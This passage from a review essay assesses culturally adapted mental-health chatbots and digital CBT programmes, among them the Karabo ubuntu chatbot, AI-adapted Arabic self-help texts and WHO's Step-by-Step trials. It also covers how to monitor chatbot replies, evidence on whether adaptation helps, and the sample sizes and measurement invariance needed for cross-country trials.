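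Two psychologists also assessed 200 replies for safety. They agreed that 80% of the models' replies neither caused new distress nor worsened existing distress, against 28% of replies from Reddit users. The Reddit replies were top-voted comments from strangers and had an average empathy rating of only 2.77 out of 5, so we can't infer much about how the models compare with a trained peer supporter or a grandmother on the Friendship Bench. The psychologists did not agree that the other 20% of the models' replies were harmless in this sense. Liu and colleagues advise against using their method without human checks and large-scale safety testing.

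The three models in the table are small, with seven or eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Liu and colleagues found similar patterns in two models with 70 billion parameters. The leading models of late 2026 are far more capable and may need less detailed instructions, but a charity that runs a small model on its own computer would face much the same problems seen in this test.

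Developers can also write guidelines for the whole service rather than for the model. Lebese and Tsibolane propose a framework for Africa that includes several languages, design for mobile phones and links to healthcare. The framework could help a team plan a service, but its principles are too general to determine how a model should answer a particular message.

### Training on rewritten conversations

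A prompt can only draw on what a model has already learned. If a model's training data included few conversations about distress in South Africa, a developer may have to provide some. In fine-tuning, the developer supplies many messages paired with good replies, and software adjusts the model's parameters to make similar replies more likely.

Forane, Ezugwu and colleagues (2026), in *An Ubuntu-Guided Large Language Model Framework for Cognitive Behavioral Mental Health Dialogue*, fine-tuned a model to combine CBT with *ubuntu*. They lacked a large collection of African counselling conversations, so they adapted CACTUS, a dataset of about 31,000 artificial CBT sessions. They selected sessions that used either behavioural activation, which helps people plan activities that improve their mood, or cognitive restructuring, which helps them question harsh thoughts. They split these sessions into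 5,711 single exchanges between a client and a counsellor.

An early GPT model then rewrote the counsellor's replies in five steps:

1. It added *ubuntu* ideas. For example, a counsellor might ask how the client's family would see the situation as well as what evidence supports a thought.
2. It simplified the English, because most South Africans have another first language.
3. It replaced words such as "depression" with descriptions of how a person feels, such as "tired".
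4. It added a Bible verse where it judged that one would help. A random draw limited how often this happened.
5. It added one of 100 African proverbs in a similar way. If a proverb didn't fit, the software tried up to three others.

The paper is inconsistent about the first step, which matters most. It defines *ubuntu* through connectedness, competency and consciousness, but its account of the rewriting lists control, commitment and challenge, which come from American research on coping with stress. The chatbot's published instructions also have "Contentedness" where "connectedness" should be. These may only be errors in the write-up, but if they were in the real prompts, the model received a confused account of the philosophy it was supposed to apply.

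The training examples pair counsellors who quote African proverbs with clients whose words are unchanged from the original dataset. A model trained on them could learn how to sound more South African, but not how South Africans describe distress. Forane and colleagues acknowledge that the GPT model learned about *ubuntu* from mostly Western training data, and call the result a "synthetic approximation" of adapted dialogue.

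Karabo is a chatbot made by fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, with three passes through the training examples. Its name is familiar in South Africa, and its system prompt included instructions to avoid clinical terms and, where appropriate, to assume the user was Christian. The researchers report no comparison with the same model before fine-tuning, so the prompt alone might have produced much of Karabo's behaviour.

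### How the team evaluated Karabo

Three South African psychologists rated samples of the rewritten data. Their average ratings out of 5 were 3.82 for the first three steps, 3.86 for the proverbs and 2.36 for the Bible verses. One said they would generally not bring religious remarks into psychological practice.

Forane and colleagues attribute the low rating to the secular habits of Western psychology and take it as further evidence that spiritual adaptation is needed. On this reasoning, either a high or a low rating would support the Bible verses. The explanation is also doubtful because, according to the paper, two of the psychologists they worked with have a background in African psychology. A simpler explanation is that these experts thought the verses were a bad idea.

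The team tested the chatbot itself on nine invented cases, written with psychologists including one of the raters. Software called UniEval estimated how natural, understandable and coherent Karabo's replies were. The average scores were mostly above 0.9 out of 1, but UniEval doesn't measure cultural fit or whether advice is safe. The team judged Karabo's use of CBT and *ubuntu* themselves.

The transcripts are more informative than the scores. In one, the user says their ear has been itching and people may be talking behind their back. This seems to refer to the belief that an itching ear means someone is talking about you. Karabo never mentions the ear and repeatedly suggests talking to the family. In another, the user wonders whether their life has any purpose. Karabo's first reply is kind and suggests confiding in someone trustworthy, but doesn't ask about suicidal thoughts.

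No users have tried Karabo in a study. The journal version of Forane and colleagues' paper, published in August 2026, still lists user testing as future work. The project shows that a small team can produce a fluent chatbot that talks about family and faith, but it doesn't show whether anyone in South Africa would prefer it or feel better after using it.

### Whether one philosophy can stand for a country

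The best argument for building on *ubuntu* is that every chatbot's advice reflects some values by default. Jeripity Venkata found that the leading models' advice favours the individual when users don't mention a country. Nobody asked South Africans whether they wanted that default. *Ubuntu* at least comes from the region, and many people there value it.

South Africa has twelve official languages and large differences in wealth, religion and family life. Forane and colleagues reason that because most South Africans are Christian, it is safe to assume that a client probably is. If 85% of users were Christian, that assumption would be wrong for about one user in seven, such as a Muslim in Durban or someone who has left a church that rejected them. Many of the Christian users might not want scripture from a chatbot either.

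One of the invented cases shows how this can go wrong. The user feels worthless, fears that their family will cast them out, and wants to try music, which falls below the family's standards. Karabo gives good advice when it suggests talking to a supportive older sister, but it ends the conversation with a verse from Proverbs, even though the user never mentions religion.

Earlier in that conversation, Karabo says it is important to do things that make you happy even if others want something else. Forane and colleagues suggest a reply closer to *ubuntu*: "Your family values you, even if they don't always express it clearly." A chatbot can't know this, and if the family really is about to throw the user out, the reply could persuade the user to ignore the danger. *Ubuntu* describes how people ought to treat each other, and a particular family may not live up to it.

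A safer design would have Karabo ask whether faith or family is a source of strength for the user, and bring in prayer or relatives only if the answer is yes. It does something close to this in one transcript, where it suggests a short prayer or reflection to a user who wants to feel calmer, asks whether they would like guidance, and leads a prayer when they ask for one.

### Using AI to adapt a fixed text

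A language model can also write a text that clinicians then check and leave unchanged, which restores the main advantage of a script.

*Cultural Relevance and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Techniques* (Demetry, Carlbring and Andersson, 2026) compared AI with a psychologist at translating two Swedish self-help texts into Arabic and adapting them culturally. One text was about gradually facing a feared situation, and the other was about noticing automatic thoughts. The prompt told the AI to work as a licensed psychologist and listed the eight domains of the Ecological Validity Model. The psychologist, who came from Syria and was fluent in Swedish, received the same instructions without the role. He took four and a half hours, including two for reviewing and proofreading.

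The raters were 128 Arabic-speaking immigrants, refugees and children of immigrants, nearly all in Sweden, Denmark or Germany. Each read two texts without knowing who or what had adapted them. The cultural relevance questionnaire has five questions, and total scores range from 5 to 25.

| Average cultural relevance | AI | Psychologist |
|---|---|---|
| First text read: facing fears | 18.19 | 15.97 |
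| First text read: automatic thoughts | 18.81 | 16.81 |
| Second text read: facing fears | 18.78 | 17.41 |
| Second text read: automatic thoughts | 17.59 | 18.44 |

In the first ratings, the AI texts scored about two points higher than the psychologist's (P = .02). The standard deviation was about four points, so the effect size is roughly 0.5. In the second ratings, the difference was not significant (P = .72). The raters found the two sets of texts about equally acceptable both times.

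The first result could be due to chance, because the researchers compared AI with the psychologist four times, on two measures in two rounds. If there were no real difference and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below .05 would be 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. Demetry and colleagues sensibly conclude only that people may see the AI and psychologist texts as similarly relevant, not that AI is better.

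The raters may also differ from the people who would use such texts. About three quarters had a university degree, and the study did not require them to need treatment. The researchers excluded 453 of the 581 people who completed the study because they either were not Arabic-speaking immigrants or refugees or had finished in under ten minutes. Arabic also has plenty of text for models to learn from, so AI might do much worse in a language with less, such as Luganda.

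Only one psychologist took part, and another might have written better or worse texts. The study also didn't compare the adapted texts with a plain translation, so it can't show whether adaptation by either AI or the psychologist made the texts more relevant. It didn't measure health outcomes.

AI would probably save less time than the comparison suggests. Even if it wrote instantly, someone would still have to check the text, which took the psychologist two of his four and a half hours. It also couldn't replace the interviews and draft-testing behind STARS, because a team can't learn from it what a 19-year-old in Zarqa finds patronising. A more promising use is to produce a first draft for local users and clinicians to criticise in detail.

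### Checking replies after release

A chatbot built on a language model can change when the company behind the model releases a new version, even if the developer does nothing, whereas a reviewed script stays the same until someone edits it. In the experiment by Xie and colleagues, a sentence that clearly improved GPT-4o's replies made no significant difference to DeepSeek-V3's. A developer who switched models to save money could therefore lose the benefit of a tested prompt without noticing.

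As a simple precaution, developers can keep a fixed set of test messages in every language the service offers and rerun them whenever the model or prompt changes. Local clinicians could write some of them around known weak points, such as the idiom "tension". The set should also include messages that represent users who don't fit the local norm. For Karabo, a test could count how often the chatbot quotes the Bible to users who haven't mentioned religion.

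Test messages can't cover everything that real users write, so someone also has to review real conversations. *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring* describes software for this purpose and argues for "continuous, independent oversight", partly because of the risk that people will turn to a chatbot in a crisis instead of contacting a professional, or will treat it as a clinical authority. Independence matters because a company has an interest in finding few problems in its own product.

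Software can check every conversation, but the low scores Azime and colleagues found for African languages suggest that it may be weakest in the languages where checking is most needed. If the checker and the chatbot both misread Luganda, the checker may approve the chatbot's mistakes.

People who know the language therefore need to read a sample of replies, and the sample has to be large enough in each language:

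Chance of seeing no errors = (1 − error rate)^(number of replies read)

If a service sent 10,000 replies in English and 400 in Luganda each month, reviewers who read a random 5% would see about 500 in English and 20 in Luganda. If one Luganda reply in 20 contained a serious error, they would have a 36% chance of finding none (0.95²⁰ = 0.36). Reading 60 Luganda replies would reduce that chance to about 5%. Reviewers therefore need to read a higher percentage of the replies in languages with fewer users.

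Reviewing conversations also reduces users' privacy, and one person left the first STARS trial over privacy concerns. A service should tell users before they start whether people may read their messages, and should remove names and places before anyone reviews them. It could also let users opt out of review, but the people who opt out may be those with the most to hide from their families, and reviewers would learn least about them.

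According to the review *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, the European Union's AI Act sets strict requirements for transparency and human oversight of high-risk systems such as those used in healthcare, and several US states have passed laws on chatbots in clinical settings. Where no rules cover mental health chatbots specifically, as in the Arab countries that El Hajj and colleagues reviewed, developers would have to decide how much checking to do. A health ministry or charity that pays for a chatbot could contractually require regular checks in each language.

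## Whether adaptation improves use and outcomes

The STARS trial in Jordan had no group that used an unadapted chatbot, so it could not show what adaptation added. Most research on cultural adaptation has the same limitation, which is a major reason some reviews conclude that adaptation works and others that it adds little.

To measure what adaptation adds, a study has to compare the adapted programme with the translated one, not with a waiting list. In an invented example, a translated CBT programme has an effect size of 0.45 compared with a waiting list, and a fully adapted version has one of 0.50. A reviewer who compares the adapted version with the waiting list will correctly report a medium benefit, but adaptation adds only 0.05 of it, which is next to nothing.

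### Face-to-face therapy

The best evidence for adaptation comes from treatments that people deliver. *A Meta-Analysis of Cultural Adaptations of Psychological Interventions* (Hall, Ibaraki and colleagues, 2016) pooled 78 studies with 13,998 participants, nearly all from ethnic minorities in the United States or from other countries. Adapted programmes did better than the comparison conditions, with an effect size of 0.67. But in 36% of the studies, the comparison group got no treatment. In the 13% (about ten studies) that compared an adapted treatment with the same treatment unadapted, the effect size was 0.52.

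This is the most direct evidence that adaptation itself helps, and 0.52 is a worthwhile gain. But at least nine of those ten or so studies took place in the United States, with groups such as Mexican American children and African American youth, so they are weak evidence about people in Uganda or Pakistan and even weaker evidence about chatbots.

The figures may also be too high. Hall and colleagues plotted the studies by size and result, and the lopsided pattern suggested that some small studies with disappointing results had never been published. They calculated that it would take 1,055 unpublished studies with no effect to make the overall benefit negligible. Adapted treatments are therefore very unlikely to have no effect, but the benefit may still be overestimated, and the calculation applies only to the 0.67, not the 0.52.

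Other reviewers are less convinced of the benefit. Effects in earlier meta-analyses ranged from almost none to large. *Systemic Intervention Through Relational Savoring* (2025), an article on working with Asian American families, notes that only a few studies have found adapted CBT more effective than standard CBT, and that many studies had no comparison group. This is compatible with an average effect of 0.52, because pooling small studies can reveal an effect that each one misses, but it does mean that the average is based on very little evidence.

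### The "four times" claim

*Culturally adapted mental health interventions* (Griner and Smith, 2006), a meta-analysis of 76 studies, found an average effect size of 0.45 for adapted treatments. Treatments aimed at one cultural group were four times as effective as treatments given to groups of clients from various cultures. People often repeat the "four times" figure as a comparison between adapted and ordinary treatments.

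That comparison is between two kinds of adapted treatment, so it can't show how much better they are than unadapted ones. It may support making a programme for one group instead of a general "multicultural" one, but the studies of each kind probably differed in other ways, such as the clients' problems and the therapists' skill. Griner and Smith also found that, for clients whose native language was not English, treatment in that language was twice as effective as treatment in English. This comparison is more useful to a chatbot developer, though the studies in it probably differed in other ways too.

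Hall and colleagues' review contains another number that could be used to support the claim. In 16 studies, the odds of remission, meaning that a person no longer has the disorder, were 4.68 times greater with adapted treatments. Odds are the number of people who recover divided by the number who don't. If 20% of a comparison group recovered, their odds would be 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 4.68 gives 1.17, which corresponds to 54% recovering. That is 2.7 times as many people, not 4.68 times. Many of the comparison groups had also received no treatment. Compared with the same treatment without adaptation, the odds were 3.27 times greater.

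### Dropout and adherence in digital programmes

Developers often hope that adaptation will keep users interested. *Retention and Engagement in Culturally Adapted Digital Mental Health Interventions* (Tandon, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 23 randomised trials with 4,656 participants. Median dropout was 18.7%, and median adherence was 71%. The researchers link deep adaptation, developed together with local people, to dropout below 11% and adherence above 75%, and surface adaptation to dropout of up to 56%.

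Their own table of studies doesn't support this pattern, and it disagrees with their text about several programmes:

| Programme | What the developers did | Dropout in the text | Dropout in the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insomnia app, China | Used local ideas about sleep | 6.09% | 11% |
| Spanish-language programme for substance use, United States | Told stories in the style of a telenovela | 8.4% | 12% |
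| Insomnia website for Black women, United States | Revised it with stakeholders | 10.5% | 22% |
| Mindfulness programme for students, China | Tailored it after focus groups | Not given | 9% |
| Substance use app for American Indian and Alaska Native patients | Designed it with Native clinicians, people with lived experience and community reviewers | Not given | 49% |
| Insomnia website for international students, Germany | Translated it into English and changed its content | 56% | 56% |

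The Chinese mindfulness programme is the only one in the table with a dropout rate below 11%. The app for American Indian and Alaska Native patients is one of the most thoroughly adapted programmes in the review, but about half its users dropped out. They may have left for reasons unrelated to culture, since people in treatment for drug and alcohol problems often leave early. The low dropout in other trials may also have been unrelated to culture.

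The 56% comes from a single trial, and the programme's developers did more than translate it. They removed an exercise that restricts time in bed, cut the course from six modules to three and used students as examples. Tandon and colleagues list these changes in the table but call the programme "non-adapted" in the text. The trial also recruited students from many cultures, so it's hard to say which culture a deeper adaptation would have been for.

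The review's other examples of high dropout after basic adaptation are two reports on a programme for people with HIV in China, delivered through the messaging app WeChat. Both seem to come from the same trial, and one is a three-year follow-up, when large losses are normal. The table lists the other with 50% dropout and 100% adherence. By the review's definitions, this means that half the users did not complete the programme but the average user completed every session, which is impossible.

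Tandon and colleagues acknowledge one clear exception to their pattern. An online course to prevent depression after childbirth lost 87% of its participants, even though its developers had revised it in response to users' feedback.

Also, none of the review's 23 entries describes a chatbot, and several programmes were not fully digital. These include a telephone programme for Hispanic adults with epilepsy, a mindfulness course over Zoom in Pakistan, in-person groups for pregnant women in Iran and in-person family sessions in Ecuador. People may keep going to a group because they like the other members or don't want to let the leader down, and neither reason would apply to a chatbot.

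The review pools no comparison with unadapted programmes, so its median dropout of 18.7% cannot show whether adaptation reduces dropout. The figure also depends heavily on which studies reviewers include. An earlier review, *Cultural adaptation of internet- and mobile-based interventions for mental disorders* (Spanhel, Balci and colleagues, 2021), found that on average only 50.6% of users completed every session of an adapted programme.

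### Reviews that find little benefit

Spanhel and colleagues reviewed 55 articles about 42 adapted programmes, and none of the articles directly compared an adapted version with the original. The researchers identified 17 things that developers had changed, such as the characters, the language and the goals of treatment, and counted how many of them had been changed in each programme. The average was 11.6. Programmes with more changes were not significantly more effective, and their users were not significantly more likely to finish.

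This is weak evidence that adaptation doesn't matter. The analysis of effectiveness covered only about 15 programmes, so only a correlation above 0.5 would have counted as significant. The scoring also gives every change one point, whether it is translation or rethinking the goals of treatment, although the second may take far more work and matter far more to users. Spanhel and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis that did find larger effects for digital programmes with more adaptation.

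They also compared the results of adapted programmes with results for the originals from other trials. Some adapted programmes did better than the originals and others did worse. For immigrants in Australia, which version did better depended on the questionnaire. One depression scale gave an effect size of 0.91 for the adapted programme and 0.63 for the original, while another gave 0.49 and 0.86. In most of the pairs with completion figures, a smaller share of users finished the adapted programme than the original.

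Adapted programmes often go to people with less money, less privacy or more stigma to face. Some of them would have stopped sooner with the original, so higher dropout does not show that adaptation drives people away. A Dutch online treatment for depression had a medium effect among Dutch users, of whom 17% dropped out. Turkish immigrants who received an adapted version did not improve significantly more than the comparison group, and 42% had dropped out by the end of treatment. No Turkish immigrants received the original, so the adaptation may have helped a great deal or not at all.

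In a companion review, *Culturally adapting internet- and mobile-based health promotion interventions*, Balci, Spanhel and colleagues (2022) examined 13 randomised trials with 10,747 participants on smoking, diet, exercise, alcohol and safer sex. Compared with active alternatives, such as another health programme, the adapted tools had an effect size of 0.10 in the short term and 0.20 in the long term, but neither was statistically significant. The researchers conclude that adapting such tools may not repay the work involved.

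That conclusion goes beyond the evidence. The long-term result is compatible with anything from a slight disadvantage (−0.11) to a medium benefit (0.51). The paper also reports these averages despite stating that the trials varied too much to pool. None of the trials compared an adapted tool with an unadapted one, so a poor result could mean that the original programme was poor. In nine of the 13 trials, the developers had made only surface changes. A benefit may also be harder to show in health promotion, since Hall and colleagues found an effect size of 0.25 for adapted prevention programmes and 0.76 for adapted treatments.

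Exercise was the exception, with a significant long-term effect size of 0.48. Two of the three trials behind this figure tested tools with deep changes, but none of the three compared its tool with an unadapted exercise programme. The comparison groups in two trials received information about health topics other than exercise, and in the third they received only an activity tracker and instructions for wearing it. The result shows that exercise programmes get people to exercise more, and it would probably have been similar without adaptation.

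### A direct comparison

The closest thing to a direct test of adaptation in a digital tool is *Effect of Cultural Adaptation of a Smartphone-Based Self-Help Programme* (Heim, Burchert and colleagues, 2024), a trial that randomly assigned 222 Albanian-speaking immigrants in Switzerland and Germany to one of two versions of WHO's Step-by-Step. Both versions were in Albanian, and Albanian speakers had commented on the text and pictures of the surface-adapted version.

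For the deep version, the researchers first studied how Albanian-speaking immigrants in Switzerland understood distress. Many saw suffering as a part of life that comes from God or fate and that people must endure. The team added local idioms of distress, an exercise that connected the treatment to these beliefs, and a task in which users considered how the programme might benefit their family or community. They made most changes in the introduction to motivate people to continue.

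Five of the 112 people with the surface version completed three of the five sessions, as did six of the 110 with the deep version. With numbers this small, the true difference could be anywhere from about five percentage points in favour of the surface version to about seven in favour of the deep one. A modest benefit from the deep version is therefore still possible, but a large one is unlikely in these conditions.

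More than half the participants dropped out while filling in the first questionnaires, before they had seen either version. Only 18 people answered the questionnaires after treatment, so the researchers couldn't analyse symptoms. They had planned for 320 people to complete the first questionnaires, but only 97 did, despite social media campaigns, influencers, community events and a visit to a mosque. They stopped the trial early when the recruitment money ran out.

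Heim and colleagues offer several possible reasons, including stigma, fatalism and the lack of regular human contact. About a quarter of those who gave their background had been born in Switzerland or Germany and might have preferred a programme in German or French. In a follow-up article, *Why Did Our Trial Not Work Out?*, the team also considers that the programme may not have been what this community needed, in which case adapting its wording or examples would not have solved the problem.

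There seems to be no randomised trial from 2025 or 2026 that compares adapted and unadapted versions of a digital mental health tool. The study by Demetry and colleagues instead compared texts adapted by AI with texts adapted by a psychologist.

### Human support, vague labels and missing results

Human support may explain some of the success that researchers attribute to adaptation. Tandon and colleagues found the best results in studies that combined cultural tailoring with human support, so it is unclear which of the two was responsible. Developers had changed the human guidance as part of the adaptation in 22 of the 42 programmes that Spanhel and colleagues reviewed.

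Trials of Step-by-Step suggest roughly how much contact with helpers could matter. In two trials in Lebanon, trained helpers contacted users every week, and 46% and 65% of participants did not complete the questionnaires after treatment. In the Albanian trial, helpers replied only when users contacted them, and 92% of participants did not complete the questionnaires. The populations and recruitment also differed, so contact may not explain the whole gap. The gap is still larger than any shown for deep adaptation of a digital programme.

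Labels such as "surface" and "deep" make it even harder to compare studies. *Adapting evidence-informed complex population health interventions for new contexts* (2019) reviewed guidance on adaptation and found no paper with a specific method for telling the two apart. Reviewers have to decide for themselves, often from a short description. Knowing the results may also influence them, because a programme with high dropout is easy to dismiss afterwards as superficial. The classification would be fairer if the people making it had not seen the dropout figures.

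Missing results probably make adaptation look better than it is. Of the 23 trials in Tandon and colleagues' review, only 17 reported dropout and 14 reported adherence. Teams whose users soon lost interest have less reason to publish these figures. Tandon and colleagues rated 91% of the trials as good, but they used a checklist meant for cross-sectional studies, which observe people at one point in time. It is poorly suited to finding faults in randomised trials.

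The favourable and unfavourable findings are compatible. Adapted treatments can clearly help people, and direct comparisons in face-to-face therapy suggest that adaptation contributes to this, at least among American minorities. Most research on digital tools does not test whether adaptation contributes, and the one direct comparison was too small to detect a modest benefit. Deep adaptation may well help some groups with some problems, but there is little evidence that it reliably reduces dropout.

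### Whether adaptation is worth its cost

Balci and colleagues argue that adaptation takes substantial effort and has mostly produced no significant benefit. Hall and colleagues describe a related objection, that adaptation is an unnecessary expense if a general programme already works well enough for everyone. Adaptation can also make a treatment less effective, because a team that removes an exercise that seems foreign may be removing the part that made the treatment work.

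*Cultural and Contextual Adaptation of Digital Health Interventions* reports that adapting an existing tool is considered a cost-effective way to reach many people. The usual comparison is with developing a new tool for each group, which would cost more. Adaptation can therefore cost less than a new tool and still be poor value compared with a good translation.

In *Challenges in implementing cultural adaptations of digital health interventions*, Nittas, Daniore and colleagues (2024) reply to Balci and colleagues that the trials were too few and too varied to support such a firm conclusion. They are right, although they wrongly describe the review as having compared adapted with unadapted tools. They agree that adaptation takes time and money and needs to be justified. One rule they discuss is to adapt a tool only when it fails to engage a group, works less well for that group, or misses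 something particular about the group's problems.

This rule is sensible but hard to apply, because most trials include too few people from any minority to show whether a tool works less well for them. A health ministry that waited for proof might wait for years. Nittas and colleagues suggest weighing the evidence against how urgently people need the tool and the resources available.

None of these papers calculates what adaptation costs per person helped. That cost would depend mostly on the number of users. Suppose, again with invented figures, that adaptation costs $100,000 and raises the share of users who finish a course from 20% to 25%. With 50,000 users, 2,500 more people would finish, at $40 each, while with 500 users, 25 more would finish, at $4,000 each. By this reasoning, deep adaptation is easier to justify for Bengali than for a language with a few thousand speakers, who may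 already have the least help. AI could reduce the cost of first drafts, though people would still have to check them.

Some adaptations are necessary even without evidence that they improve outcomes. A chatbot that gives a user in Kampala an American helpline is unsafe, whatever its average effect on depression, and one that she can't read is no use to her. Developers should therefore pay for translation and correct local referrals. The value of spending on further changes, such as new stories, proverbs or a different account of what causes distress, is doubtful. A developer with a small budget might do better to spend that money on regular calls from a lay helper, but nobody has compared the two.

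## What a study comparing countries would need to measure

WHO's Step-by-Step programme helped Syrian refugees moderately in Lebanon and slightly in Egypt. In Germany and Sweden, refugees with the programme improved no more than those without it. Cultural fit may explain this pattern, since WHO and its partners did much of the cultural adaptation for Lebanon, but *A self-guided digital mental health intervention for Syrian refugees*, which reports the German and Swedish trials, describes several other differences that could also explain it.

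| | Lebanon | Egypt | Germany | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with helpers | Weekly | On request | On request | On request |
| Questionnaire for entry | PHQ-9 | K10, a general distress scale | K10 | K10 |
| Local partner organisations | Yes | Yes | No continuous link | No continuous link |
| Had started university | Not given | 12.6% | 47.6% | 50.5% |
| Unemployed | 58.7% | Not given | 16.3% | 13.0% |
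| Benefit | Small to medium | Small | None found | None found |

Any of these could explain the results. The fairest comparison is between Egypt and Germany, because both trials followed the same procedures, but their participants differed greatly in education. To find out what adaptation contributes, researchers would have to vary it within each country.

### Three groups in each country

Suppose a team has a CBT chatbot written for American students and wants to test it in Jordan and Uganda. The study could work like this:

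1. The team translates the chatbot well and fixes dull or confusing passages. Otherwise the adapted version could do better only because someone had edited it.
2. Local teams in Jordan and Uganda each adapt a copy, with the same time and budget, and log every change and the reason for it.
3. In each country, a computer randomly assigns people to a web page with basic information, the translated chatbot or the adapted chatbot.
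4. Everyone answers the same questionnaires at the start, after treatment and three months later. People in both chatbot groups get the same number of calls from helpers.

Each question then has its own comparison. The table uses invented effect sizes, measured against the web page.

| | Jordan | Uganda |
|---|---|---|
| Does the tool help? (translated against web page) | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Adapted against web page | 0.60 | 0.60 |
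| Does adaptation help? (adapted against translated) | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The team subtracts one country's adaptation benefit from the other's (0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20) to learn whether adaptation matters more in one country. If the team had tested only the adapted version against a web page, it would have found 0.60 in both countries and might have concluded that culture made no difference.

Random assignment makes the comparisons within each country fair, but researchers cannot randomly assign people to Jordan or Uganda. A gap of 0.20 would therefore show that adaptation added more in Uganda, but not why. Ugandan users may have needed it more, or the Ugandan team may have done a better job. Testing the chatbot in eight or ten countries would help separate these explanations, although each country would need its own adapted version.

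### How many people the study needs

Researchers usually choose a sample large enough to give them an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power), while accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no effect. For two equal groups, the approximate formula is:

People per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (effect size)² = 15.68 ÷ (effect size)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The 2 is there because the averages of both groups are uncertain. Comparing the benefit of adaptation in two countries involves four uncertain averages, so the 2 becomes a 4:

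People per group = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (difference between the benefits)² = 31.36 ÷ (difference)²

| What the study should detect | Size | People per group | Groups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit of the tool in one country | 0.6 | 44 | 2 | 88 |
| Benefit of adaptation in one country | 0.2 | 392 | 2 | 784 |
| Difference in that benefit between two countries | 0.2 | 784 | 4 | 3,136 |

The study would also need the web-page groups, but they could be much smaller. The last row also assumes a fairly large difference, such as adaptation adding 0.3 in Uganda and 0.1 in Jordan. To detect a difference of 0.1, the study would need 3,136 people in each of the four groups, or 12,544 in total. The need for so many people probably helps explain the lack of head-to-head trials.

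These are the numbers who must answer the final questionnaires. To allow for dropout, researchers divide by the share they expect to keep:

People to recruit = people needed ÷ share who answer at the end

*Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators* reports that 64.4% of the 977 students in an Israeli trial of conversational AI answered after three months. At that rate, a study that needs 784 people per group at the end would have to recruit 1,218 per group, or 4,872 across the four groups. The German trial of Step-by-Step planned to keep half its participants but kept only 172 of 559. At that rate, the study would have to recruit 2,548 people per group, or 10,192 in total.

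A larger sample doesn't help if different kinds of people drop out of each group. In Germany, 23% of those offered Step-by-Step answered the last questionnaires, compared with 40% of the comparison group. In Sweden the figures were 20% and 33%. The remaining answers may therefore make the programme look more effective than it is. The researchers used statistical models to fill in missing answers, but these models rely on assumptions about the people who dropped out.

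The same problem affects an encouraging result from these trials. Among people who received most of what their group was offered, distress after three months was lower with Step-by-Step (effect size 0.31). But this analysis included only the 58 of 394 people in the programme group who had completed at least four sessions. It included 264 of 349 people in the comparison group, who only had to finish one short information session. The seventh of the programme group who completed four sessions may well have been more motivated, or less ill, than the three quarters of the comparison group who completed one.

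A better plan is to work hard to reach people who stop using the chatbot. Participants in the German trial received €20 for each later questionnaire, whether or not they had used the programme. In a new study, researchers could also phone people who don't respond and ask only the two or three most important questions.

### When equal scores mean different things

Comparing countries also requires measurement invariance, the property that a questionnaire score means the same thing in different groups. Statisticians often describe the answer to one question like this:

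x = intercept + loading × trait + error

Here x is the person's answer and the trait is their underlying distress, which nobody can observe directly. The loading is how much the answer rises when distress rises by one unit. The intercept is the answer expected when the trait is zero. The error covers everything else that affects the answer, such as a misread question or a bad night.

The PHQ-9 scores each of its nine questions from 0 to 3. If every question in country A had an intercept of 0.5 and a loading of 0.6 (invented numbers), a group whose distress is 1 would average 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.1 on each question and 9.9 in total.

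Suppose that people in country B work long hours, sleep in crowded rooms and often lack food. They report more tiredness, poor sleep and loss of appetite than equally distressed people in country A, so each of these three questions has an intercept of 1.1 in country B. The average score there is 1.7 on each of the three questions and 11.7 in total. The Lebanese trials of Step-by-Step admitted people who scored 10 or more, so the average person in country B would qualify, while the equally distressed average person in country A would not.

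PHQ-9 scores in the Israeli trial had a standard deviation of 5.16 before treatment, so the gap of 1.8 points would be about 0.35 standard deviations. That is larger than the effect researchers hope to find, since adaptation might add 0.2.

A shifted intercept matters less for a comparison within one country. If everyone in country B scores 1.8 points too high, the error cancels when researchers subtract the adapted group's average from the translated group's. The error still affects who gets into the trial, since a cut-off of 10 would admit less distressed people in country B, who have less room to improve.

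A difference in loadings does not cancel out. Suppose a chatbot reduces distress by 0.5 in both countries, but the loading is 0.6 in country A and 0.4 in country B. PHQ-9 scores would fall by 9 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 2.7 points in A and 1.8 in B, so the chatbot would seem to work 50% better in A. Dividing each result by its own country's standard deviation would remove only part of this false difference, because a lower loading reduces the spread in scores that comes from distress but not the spread that comes from random error.

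To check for invariance, researchers fit a series of increasingly strict models to people's answers. The first requires only that the same questions measure the same trait in both countries. The second also requires equal loadings, and the third adds equal intercepts. For questions with only a few possible answers, such as those in the PHQ-9, the third model usually tests whether people in both countries move from one answer to the next at the same levels of distress. If the fit gets much worse at any step, scores are not fully comparable. If one question causes the poor fit, researchers can drop it or let it differ between countries. Interviews can show why it failed, for example because people took a question about tiredness to be about work.

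Evidence of measurement invariance applies only to the groups compared. The PHQ-9 might show invariance between two European languages but not between Arabic and Luganda, so the team would need to test for invariance in the groups it plans to compare before the trial, while it could still change the questions.

Reliability figures can't replace this test. In the German and Swedish trials, a 25-question checklist of anxiety and depression had reliabilities of 0.92 and 0.93, where 1 is perfect. These figures show that people's answers to different questions agree with one another within each country, but they would be just as high if everyone in Sweden scored three points too high.

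The chatbot can also change how people answer. STARS teaches young Jordanians that headaches may be a sign of stress. Someone who learns this may start reporting headaches she used to blame on the weather, so her score could rise even as her distress falls. If only the adapted version includes this lesson, a comparison of the two versions will be biased even within one country. The team could check for this bias by repeating the invariance test after treatment, this time comparing users of the two versions.

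### Adding local measures of distress

A questionnaire can pass every test of invariance and still leave out what people complain about most, so the team should add a local measure in each country. Interviewers would ask people how someone in trouble feels and behaves, collect the idioms of distress they use, and turn the most common complaints into short questions. They would then check whether people score higher when neighbours or clinicians consider them unwell. The Friendship Bench trial in Zimbabwe used such a scale, with 14 questions about local symptoms.

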